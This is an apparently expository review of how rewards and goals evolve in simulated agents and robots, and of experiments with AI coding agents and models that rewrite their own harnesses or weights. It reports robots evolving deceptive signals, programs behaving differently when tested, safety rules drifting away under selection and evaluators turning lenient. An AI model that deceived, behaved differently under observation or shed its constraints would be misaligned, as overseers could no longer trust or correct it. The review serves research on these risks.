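David Ackley and Michael Littman built a system of this kind at the research company Bellcore. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes agents that live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns the same information into a number that rates the agent's current situation. If the rating rises after a move, the agent adjusts its action network to make that move more likely in similar situations. If the rating falls, the agent makes the move less likely. Learning never changes the evaluation network, so an agent's goals stay the same throughout its life.

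If an agent's evaluation network gives 0.4 for open ground and 0.6 for a square beside a plant, the agent will learn to approach plants. If a mutation makes the network give 0.6 for a square beside a carnivore, the agent will learn to approach carnivores and will probably die young. Nobody scores the agents; they reproduce when they have enough energy and die when they run out of energy or health, so selection acts on the evaluation network through the behaviour it produces.

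Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before they died out. On average, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) object that the original paper gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests. They rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping every trial at step 2,000.

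| Agents with neural networks | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| None (random walk) | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The order of the first two and the weak result for evolution alone agree with the original. But adding evolution to learning gains only 60 steps, about 6 percent, and evolution alone does worse than a random walk. The 2,000-step trials may be too short for selection to achieve much. Each step of movement uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, so an agent that starts full and never eats can move for 333 steps, about a sixth of a trial.

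Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced each network with a list of two soft if-then rules. These agents survived for 1,277 steps with learning and evolution, and for 1,149 with learning alone. Even with learning alone, they survived longer than the neural agents did with learning and evolution. In this world, how agents represented their behaviour and judgements affected survival more than whether the judgements could evolve.

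In the early generations of Ackley and Littman's experiment, the genes that made the evaluation network rate food highly stayed almost constant across the population, while the genes for approaching food varied. Later the pattern reversed, as agents came to inherit the habit of approaching food and the genes for valuing food became more variable. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as the Baldwin effect, in which descendants are born with behaviour that their ancestors had to learn. An agent that approaches food from birth loses little if its judgement of food is faulty, so selection no longer removes the faults.

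An observer could easily miss this value drift, because the agents go to the food throughout. The damage would appear if they had to learn again, for example after food changed in appearance, because they would be learning from a corrupted judgement. A researcher could test for this drift by scrambling the action networks of early and late agents and comparing how well each group relearns.

Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It eventually died out, so a long period of success does not guarantee continued survival.

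### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

The judgements in this world were fairly easy to evolve because, as Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, which determine who reproduces and who dies. Batali and Grundy removed that help in their own simulations. One of their worlds has 16 states, each written as four binary digits, and each of the agent's four actions flips one digit. A state with two 1s adds a point of fitness, a state with three or four subtracts one, and the rest have no effect on fitness. In some of their simulations the agents evolved fairly accurate judgements of such states. The judgements also tended to contain systematic distortions, which often made useful behaviour more likely.

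An inherited goal can therefore be useful because it is inaccurate. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain this with a definition. Take a particular learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness function F. Each reward function r leads the agent to live a certain life, h, in each environment. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h).

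Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F.

An invented example shows how they can differ. An agent has two turns a day. In the morning it can eat a crumb or drink. In the afternoon it can drink or, if it drank in the morning, eat a meal. The crumb adds 1 to fitness, the meal adds 5 and water adds nothing. The agent's rewards match these values, but it always takes the available action with the highest immediate reward.

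| Reward for drinking | Morning | Afternoon | Fitness per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward equals fitness) | Crumb | Drink, because it cannot eat | 1 |
| 2 | Drink | Meal | 5 |
| 6 | Drink | Drink | 0 |

Any drinking reward between 1 and 5 gives the highest fitness, although drinking itself adds none. The reward makes up for the learner's short-sightedness. A far-sighted agent wouldn't need the reward, because it would compare the 5 units from the meal with the 1 from the crumb.

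*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a related definition, in which a reward function is aligned with evolution when maximizing the reward also maximizes fitness. Rewards of 0 and 2 for drinking both meet this condition, because the plan with the highest total reward is to drink and then eat the meal. The short-sighted agent finds that plan only when the reward is 2. A reward of 6 fails the condition because drinking twice then earns the most.

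Suppose the world then changes so that the agent can eat without drinking first. The agent with a reward of 2 still drinks every morning and gains 5 units a day, while an agent rewarded only for food eats both the crumb and the meal and gains 6. Selection would start to remove the liking for water that it had previously favoured.

Singh and colleagues found the same kind of difference in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Their agents gained fitness only by eating, could not eat while thirsty, and became thirsty again at random after drinking. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. No function without a thirst penalty did as well. Some functions rewarded relief from thirst so strongly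 that the agents drank too much and ate too rarely.

These agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and would eventually find the best behaviour even without a penalty for thirst. The penalty probably helped because the agents' lifetimes were finite and a hint about water shortened the search.

In a second experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only during the second half of each life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. The agents opened boxes for 10,000 steps without any benefit, so they already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

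Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by testing every candidate on a list, so their results show which rewards selection would favor, but not how long a lineage would keep them. The results also show that a breeder should not expect evolved goals to match the fitness function, even when selection works perfectly. The goals will also reflect the environment and the learner's weaknesses, both of which can change.

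### Rewards in robot colonies

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and Stefan Elfwing used robots called Cyber Rodents to study how rewards evolve. According to *Look Who's Evolving Now*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), each robot has two wheels, a camera that detects batteries and other robots, electrode "teeth" for recharging, and an infrared port for exchanging genomes, or "mating".

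Uchibe and Doya fixed the rewards for avoiding collisions, recharging and mating, and let evolution supply additional rewards that encouraged useful exploration. Singh and colleagues note that the learning method guaranteed that the evolved rewards would not alter the behaviour the robots finally settled on. Mutation could therefore affect how quickly a robot learned, but not the long-run goals the designers had set. The guarantee applies to learning that continues indefinitely, and a robot may do a good deal of harm while it is still learning.

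Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had only a few robots for *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, so each robot hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. The agents learned basic survival behaviours during their lives. Across generations, evolution changed their reward functions, the rule for switching between behaviours and the settings of the learning method. Selection took place without the agents reporting their fitness to one another.

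Such a colony can develop more than one set of dispositions. Popular Science's *Left To Their Own Devices, Robots Evolve Into Diverse Populations* reports that two different mating strategies arose within a single population in a later study that covered 1,000 generations. An engineer who tested one robot from that colony could therefore be wrong about how the others behave.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents that are born, inherit rewards for eating and moving, and die, without anyone ranking them. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving. When food was scarcer, or moved from time to time, the agents evolved smaller rewards for moving. The simulation also included poor and poisonous foods, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

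A mistaken liking for an unimportant food hardly affects the number of offspring, so selection does little to correct it. If the same is true of constraints on AI agents, those that matter only in rare situations would drift first, even if those situations are the most dangerous.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, considers agents whose goals people cannot specify in advance. Programmers can write a good reward function for a clear task, such as getting the highest score in a game. An open-ended environment has no such task, which is a reason to let rewards keep evolving, but this also leaves the designer without a fixed standard for measuring drift.

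### Honest and misleading signals

The robots in another series of experiments had no evaluation network. Instead, their disposition to help other robots find food evolved. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only from very close, by the colour of the floor. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent on the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second on the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, without losing points.

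A robot that signals near food risks being crowded out, because only eight of the ten robots fit around the food. Suppose signalling loses a robot 2 points through crowding and earns each of its nine companions 1 point. If all ten signal, each gains 9 − 2 = 7 points. If one stays silent, it gains 9, while each of the others gains only 8 − 2 = 6. Selection of the best individuals would then favour silence, although a colony in which nobody signals gains nothing.

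The researchers formed each colony from either ten genetically identical robots or ten unrelated ones. They bred the next generation from either the best fifth of all individuals or all members of the best fifth of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies and 500 generations per run. Control runs used robots with disabled lights.

| Colony members | Unit of selection | Where robots signalled | Food score compared with disabled lights |
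|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colony | Near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Higher |
| Identical | Individual | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colony | Near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual | Far from the food | Lower |

In the last case the signals were misleading. Early in each run the robots flashed at random, and since they gathered around the food, there was more blue light there. Robots that approached blue light therefore did well. Once most robots did this, a robot could mislead the others and reduce competition by flashing away from the food. At the end, the robots in 17 of the 20 runs were still attracted to blue light, though the attraction had weakened over the last 200 generations.

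All four treatments scored food and poison the same way. Whether the robots evolved to be helpful or deceptive depended only on which robots shared a colony and whether the experimenters selected individuals or whole colonies. People who breed AI agents to work in teams must similarly choose whether to score each agent or the whole team, and individual scores could favour agents that withhold useful information from their teammates.

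Among identical robots under colony selection, populations that signalled food scored 260 on average and those that signalled poison scored 197. Yet no population switched from signalling poison to signalling food in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled companions that still responded in the old way. In two other treatments, robots that used the poison signal gave it only about a fifth of the times they detected poison, compared with 82 percent in the colony-selected identical robots, and four of those populations did switch. A disposition can thus last because other agents depend on it, even if a better one is available.

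A follow-up by Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller examined signals that became uninformative. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, describes a similar contest, with food at one end of the arena and poison at the other. In her thesis, Mitri (2015) explains that the robots at first revealed the food's location by accident, which led to competition around the food and then to the joint evolution of signals and responses. The robots evolved to conceal the food, but never completely. As their light became less informative, concealment brought less advantage, until selection was too weak to remove the remaining clues.

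### Populations without a set task

Floreano and colleagues counted food as good, but the ecologist Thomas Ray set no such task in Tierra, a simulated computer that he filled with self-copying programs around 1990. His first program had 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Random changes to the memory produced mutations. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted old and faulty programs, so a program's success depended only on its ability to leave copies.

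Shorter programs could copy themselves faster. Some descendants had only 45 instructions, because they had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. If each instruction takes equally long to copy, such a parasite makes 16 copies in the time the ancestor takes to make nine. But it can't reproduce without hosts, so it can't take over entirely. Resistant hosts evolved, and so did programs that took processor time from the parasites.

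The copying routine was the most valuable part of the ancestor program in Tierra, but a lineage could lose it once it could use the copying routines of other programs. Ray did not set out to create these parasites, so Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without a designer intending it.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began in 1993, gives each program its own protected memory and virtual processor. This normally prevents the kind of parasitism seen in Tierra. Experimenters can also give extra processor time to programs that perform chosen logical operations on numbers. The programs still survive by copying themselves, but the extra time lets them do it faster. Some programs behaved differently when experimenters tested them.

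In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study EQU, an operation that checks whether two binary numbers agree at each digit. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned processor time, but in none of 50 when only EQU earned it. As in the box experiment by Singh and colleagues, rewards for intermediate steps determined what the population could evolve.

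Nicolas Bredeche and colleagues removed the fitness function from groups of robots. In their method, each robot follows one genome for a fixed period and broadcasts mutated copies of it to any robot within range. It then deletes the genome and picks one at random from those it has received. A robot that has received none waits until another robot comes near. Because the choice is random, a genome spreads only by reaching more robots, so its carrier must keep moving and meeting others.

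In some trials the robots could sense the direction of a "sun" that provided no energy. Populations often evolved to approach it anyway, since a shared meeting place helps genomes to spread. An equally visible landmark elsewhere would have served as well, though an observer might conclude that the robots valued the sun. The populations also survived abrupt changes in the environment, but they did so by changing their behaviour, which is a problem for an owner who needs a particular behaviour to last.

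The agents in Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) have even more influence on selection. They, rather than the experimenters, decide when to reproduce, and they die when they run out of energy, so the population can grow or shrink. Griffioen and colleagues observe that this puts the evolutionary mechanism partly under the agents' control, and that it can produce agents that reproduce a great deal or hardly at all.

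It can be hard to tell whether such a population keeps an inherited trait because it is useful. In a simulated world of food-seeking "bugs", Mark Bedau and Norman Packard attached a counter to every inherited rule. The counter goes up whenever a bug uses the rule, and offspring inherit the total along with the rule. A rule whose count stays the same is being inherited without being used. The method works only if each gene has one identifiable effect, which is true of few systems outside such simple worlds.

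### How far the results apply to language models

An evaluation network is a separate component with one output. The neural version in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's reconstruction has 28 inputs, so a researcher can look up how strongly nearby food affects an agent's judgement and compare that figure with the one for the agent's ancestor. A language model has no known component of this kind. Its dispositions depend on billions of weights and on the prompt, and the finished model usually does not include its training reward function.

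In an AI agent, the closest counterpart of the evaluation network may therefore be in the harness. It could be a written rule, or a separate model that rates the agent's attempts and so guides what it learns. The Baldwin effect suggests how such a rule could disappear. Suppose an agent's instructions forbid deleting user files, but its foundation model already avoids doing so. Removing the instruction doesn't change the agent's score, so later versions may lose it. The developer would notice the loss only after switching to a foundation model without the habit. A developer can check for this by running later versions of the harness with several foundation models.

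The goals also differ in how much interpretation they need. A preference for being near food applies to a handful of sensor readings, but an agent has to interpret "avoid unsafe shortcuts" in every new situation. Its interpretation can shift even if the wording stays the same through a thousand versions.

Floreano's robots had 30 connections each and no representation of what other robots believed, so their signals were deceptive only in their effect. Boudry argues that deception requires something with a stake in the outcome. The experiment counts against part of that argument, because a score was enough to produce deceptive signals. It doesn't indicate how often language models would evolve the same behaviour, since they start with a great deal of human text that contains both honesty and lying.

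The robot experiments are also much larger than anyone could easily afford with language models. Each of the four treatments had 20 runs of 500 generations, with 1,000 robots per generation, for a total of 10 million controllers. At one dollar per evaluation, running one treatment with language models would cost 10 million dollars.

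## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

Testing a language-model agent is expensive, so researchers who evolve such agents use much smaller populations than Floreano did. One of the best-known runs produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. Each new agent was written by an earlier one, which edited a copy of its own program.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests on programming tasks in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system starts with one deliberately simple coding agent, which has a foundation model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for displaying or replacing whole files. The agent can edit its own harness, which is Python code.

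In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance of selection rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. For example, three agents might score 40, 30 and 20 percent and have three, zero and one working children. If the system divides each score by the number of working children plus one, the results are 10, 30 and 10, so the chances are 20, 60 and 20 percent. The second-best agent is three times as likely to be picked as the best because it has no working children yet.

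A foundation model then reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark to find a weakness, and proposes a missing feature, such as a way to replace a few lines of a file. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and is one of the two best agents so far attempts another 140. The system discards children that don't run or can no longer edit code, and adds all the others to the archive, even those that score lower than their parents.

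Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent must change existing Python projects, often in several files. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of tasks that people had checked were solvable, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. Polyglot covers several programming languages and mostly requires new code in a single file. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

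A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. The agents learned to view and edit parts of files, to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best attempt, and to use information from earlier attempts. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended its lineage.

Two comparison runs each removed one part of the method. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, even after later agents had improved, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The second had no archive, so each modification built on the latest working version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than either run on both benchmarks.

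The agents could not change the foundation model or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the procedure for diagnosing weaknesses was also fixed. The score counted only solved tasks, although a separate preliminary trial targeted hallucination.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of its problems during training, and that many of the problems they often failed had faulty tests. These flaws cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between the first and last agents, because both used the same model.

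### Luck in the best score

The highest of many scores overstates an agent's ability, as it does with robot controllers. If an agent can solve half of all tasks of a given kind, its score on a test of 50 such tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points. If 80 agents were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2.4 standard errors, or 17 points, too high.

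The bias is usually smaller than that, because all the agents attempt the same tasks and luck hardly matters on the easiest and hardest ones. Suppose that every agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10. The best score among 80 agents would then be only about 7 points too high. Testing the leading agents on more tasks also helps. With 200 tasks, the standard error for a success rate of 50 percent is 3.5 points.

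The reported 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large to be luck alone, though some of it may be. If all 80 agents had still had the first agent's 20 percent success rate, the highest score among them on 60 tasks would have been about 13 points above that by chance.

Polyglot allows a more direct check. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored 14.0 and 14.2 percent. The gain shrank by almost a third, from 24.0 to 16.5 points. The best agent's 7-point fall is about one standard error, so it could have happened to an unselected agent, but selection makes a fall much more likely than a rise. The full benchmark also includes the 50 search tasks, so the agent must have scored below 30.7 percent on the rest.

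Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60 percent report results on tasks that weren't used for selection. Just 22 percent test the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, which is the only way to find out whether a good final agent came from a lucky run.

### What the successors can change

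Other self-improving coding agents differ from the Darwin Gödel Machine in what they can change and in how they choose which agents to build on.

| System | What it can change | How it chooses what to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own harness | Climbs towards higher scores, without open-ended exploration |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | An agent's score and number of children |
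| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own harness | The pooled scores of an agent and its descendants |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Results compared and shared across lineages |
| Hyperagents | Its harness and its procedure for making improvements | An agent's score and number of children |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Both of these and the evaluator | Pooled scores from an evaluator that the system can replace |
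| ELITE | Its own harness | The code of several variants, without task scores |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is based on the observation that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 60, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 42 of 60. A has the better score, but B and its descendants together solved 50 of 80 tasks (62.5 percent), compared with 32 of 80 (40 percent) for A and its descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B.

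*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the same search. For each agent, it estimates a success rate that the true rate should exceed with 95 percent probability, and it chooses the agent with the highest estimate. An agent that has solved 9 of 10 tasks gets an estimate of about 64 percent, and one that has solved 160 of 200 gets about 75 percent. This rule reduces selection bias because an agent is less likely to be chosen because of a few lucky results.

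Hyperagents address a limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks will also get better at modifying itself. The assumption is reasonable for programming, but an agent that learns to write better poetry won't necessarily become better at editing its own code. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts, including itself. On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing reward functions for robots, including on new test tasks in both areas.

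The Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its evaluator, which is useful for work that has no direct benchmark, such as writing papers. It divides the search into periods and uses the same evaluator throughout each one while other evaluators evolve. At the end of a period, the system compares them with the current evaluator on a fixed set of examples labelled by people or by objective tests. If one of them does better, it replaces the current evaluator, and the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one.

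An evaluator that evolves alongside the agents it grades could become lenient, and the agents' scores would rise without any real improvement. The fixed examples help prevent this. The researchers also collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and they rewarded later reviewers for rejecting those papers. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI work.

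On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best agent solved 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for a version with a fixed evaluator. These percentages would fit 23 and 21 tasks solved out of 28. If the set was that small, luck could easily explain the difference. In paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent, but a panel of AI reviewers judged the papers.

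### Improvement without test scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried removing task scores from the search. In each generation, their system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements and makes each one in a separate copy of the current agent. A language model then reads the seven copies, decides which of their mechanisms would work together, and builds a new agent that includes them. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read complete program output with one that reported whether a command had failed. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes fixed checks, which test whether the program runs properly but not how well it solves tasks.

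Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the two systems that select by score. All three started from the same harness, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the foundation model. The Darwin and Huxley systems used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. ELITE received no task results, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks. Each score for the three evolved agents is an average of three complete runs.

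| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Hours of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the 60 tasks that guided its search and nothing on the other benchmarks. ELITE gained almost as much on those tasks without seeing any results, so adaptation to them probably does not explain the whole gain. The starting agent probably had weaknesses that matter more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks. But ELITE did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine on those other benchmarks, which suggests that selection by score favoured changes that help on a narrow range of tasks.

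Another comparison supports this explanation, but only weakly, because it was run once. The researchers changed ELITE to keep the best of its seven copies, as measured on 30 of the Pro tasks, instead of combining them. Its Pro score rose to 91.7 percent, but it scored only 70.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0 percent on Polyglot. With a different foundation model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin system gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and none on Polyglot, the Huxley system gained 6 and 8, and ELITE gained 8.7 and 11.3.

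Without its basic checks, ELITE averaged 52.0 percent across the three benchmarks, down from 76.1 percent with them and below the starting agent's 62.7 percent.

### Models that edit their own weights

These agents changed the harness but not the foundation model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint, Fan, He and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. The model received its results on practice mathematics problems, wrote code to change some of its weights and tested the change. The researchers blocked ordinary training. At the end of each session, the model could submit its edit or withdraw it.

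In the first eight sessions with a final check on reserved problems, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best submitted edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent, on 490 problems that no session had used. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. The original model often got stuck, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish its answers more than it improved its mathematics.

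Each session restarted from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But three separate edits of different quality would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

The model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. The researchers replaced eight rows of the copy's weights with noise, which reduced its accuracy on 200 new problems from 58.5 percent to zero. The undamaged model found the fault and limited the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 percent. It also changed 19 other groups of weights unnecessarily. Its change to the damaged group alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0 percent.

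Smaller models from the same family did badly. One with 2 billion weights made no edits, one with 4 billion broke itself but withdrew its changes at the end, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got large gains from an even smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights. An outside program tested each edit on practice questions and kept those that helped, whereas Fan's models decided for themselves which edits to keep. The best edited model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 11.8 to 62.2 percent.

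The model didn't seem to understand its edits. One explanation read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." Of its 11,580 proposals, 69 percent were invalid, often because they repeated an earlier one. When the list of weights was in order, 62 percent of its valid edits were to the first layer.

Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. In one setting, random search reached at best 32.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 31.9 percent for the model's edits. On a harder set of problems, the model reached 17.3 percent, while random search found no improvement with the same budget. The model's proposals were better than chance in some cases, but much of the improvement came from testing many edits and keeping those that happened to score well.

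The researchers measured the effect of selecting the best run by also reporting runs they had chosen in advance, regardless of the result. Those runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K, while the best run in the same setting gained 49.2, about twice as much. The original model failed to finish about 90 percent of its answers, so almost any edit that stopped it from repeating itself could produce a large gain. A model that fails for other reasons may be much harder to improve this way.

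### The cost of checking

Verifying a small improvement takes many tasks. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and a researcher wants a difference of 2 percentage points between them to be twice its standard error. If their results are independent, each agent has to attempt 5,000 tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this number, but it is still likely to be far more than 60, the maximum for most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. As an agent improves and the remaining gains become smaller, confirming each one takes more tasks.

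*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured these costs while agents worked through a series of tasks. Each task counted towards an agent's accuracy before the agent could learn from it. The researchers used 105 software tasks, 89 command-line tasks and two foundation models, and counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. In a simple alternative, the agent kept a short page of notes about its failures and revised the notes every four tasks without testing the revision.

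| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Total tokens (billions) | Share of improvement tokens spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5 | 0.93 | – |
| ReasoningBank (stored memories) | 53.6 | 1.00 | None |
| Meta-Harness (edits to the harness) | 57.1 | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill (a library of skills) | 55.4 | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI (restricted edits to the harness) | 54.9 | 2.73 | 93.6% |
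| Notes on failures | 59.2 | 0.95 | None |

The three methods that tested their changes used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks themselves, mostly because they repeatedly ran old and new versions on earlier tasks to verify the changes. None of them was more accurate than the agent with notes. The notes method solved 225 of 388 tasks and Meta-Harness solved 217, a difference that could be due to chance, but Meta-Harness used almost three times as many tokens. The researchers tested only one order of the command-line tasks, and an improvement that takes many tokens might become worthwhile over a longer series.

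Verification can take an even larger share. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports one run that used about 15,000 tokens to propose and discuss changes and about 45 million to test them, or about 3,000 times as many. Developers will be tempted to save money by testing less, but less testing makes selection bias worse.

### Accumulation, transfer and new models

The harness experiments show that gains can accumulate over several rounds, but they also suggest that the gains become smaller. In one ELITE run, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0 to 86.7 percent over ten generations, but the first accepted change accounted for 21.7 of those 26.7 points. Two of the four later changes lowered the score. On DeepSWE, the version of the search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine kept improving for longer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left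 open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving beyond 80 iterations.

The evidence that improvements accumulate is weaker for self-edited weights. Ling and colleagues let some of their best models continue editing themselves, and a few improved greatly. But of three runs they had chosen in advance on the harder mathematics problems, one gained three points after eight more rounds, one gained nothing and one fell from 28.4 to 23.4 percent.

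Transfer to other benchmarks varies. In the original experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 percent scored by an agent evolved on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent reached only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, up from 20.0 percent. An agent evolved only on Python tasks also did well in other programming languages. But the later runs with DeepSeek gained nothing outside SWE-bench Pro, so an engineer can't assume that a harness evolved on one kind of task will help with another.

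There is better evidence that gains survive a change of foundation model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the first and the best SWE-bench harnesses with other models, without further evolution. The evolved harness raised the score from 23.0 to 33.0 percent with o3-mini and from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger gain than with the model used during the search. Ren, Rong and colleagues also swapped harnesses between DeepSeek and Qwen. With Qwen, the ELITE harness evolved with DeepSeek gave the best results of the three systems on all three benchmarks.

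A harness can keep working with a new model but lose most of its advantage, because the new model may perform nearly as well without it. The Red Queen experiment shows this with a single model, GPT-6 Astra, at different levels of reasoning effort. With the evolved harness, the model scored 13.3 points higher than with a standard one at low effort, 8.9 points higher at medium and 2.7 points higher at high.

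Switching to a newer foundation model can also improve an agent more than evolving its harness does. In 2026, the simple starting harness of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 64.0 percent of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harness that had evolved for two weeks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.0 percent of a different set. The comparison is therefore rough, but the newer model seems to have raised the score more than 80 rounds of self-modification did.

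### Improvement of the improver

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural if an inherited change affects how the system makes later changes. It is effective if those later changes also produce better successors for a similar budget, as measured by an independent test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is structurally recursive because each agent edits the code that will edit the next one. A comparison run with a fixed modifier suggests that this recursion also improves results, but doesn't isolate the cause. By the middle of a run, for example, the evolving modifier may be editing an agent that solves 45 percent of its tasks while the fixed one is editing an agent that solves 35 percent. Any later difference in their results could come from the modifiers or from the agents they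 are editing.

To check whether a system's procedure for making improvements has itself improved, Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which compares an early and a late modifier on the same agent with the same budget. Of 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, 23 included some related comparison, but only four kept both the agent and the budget the same.

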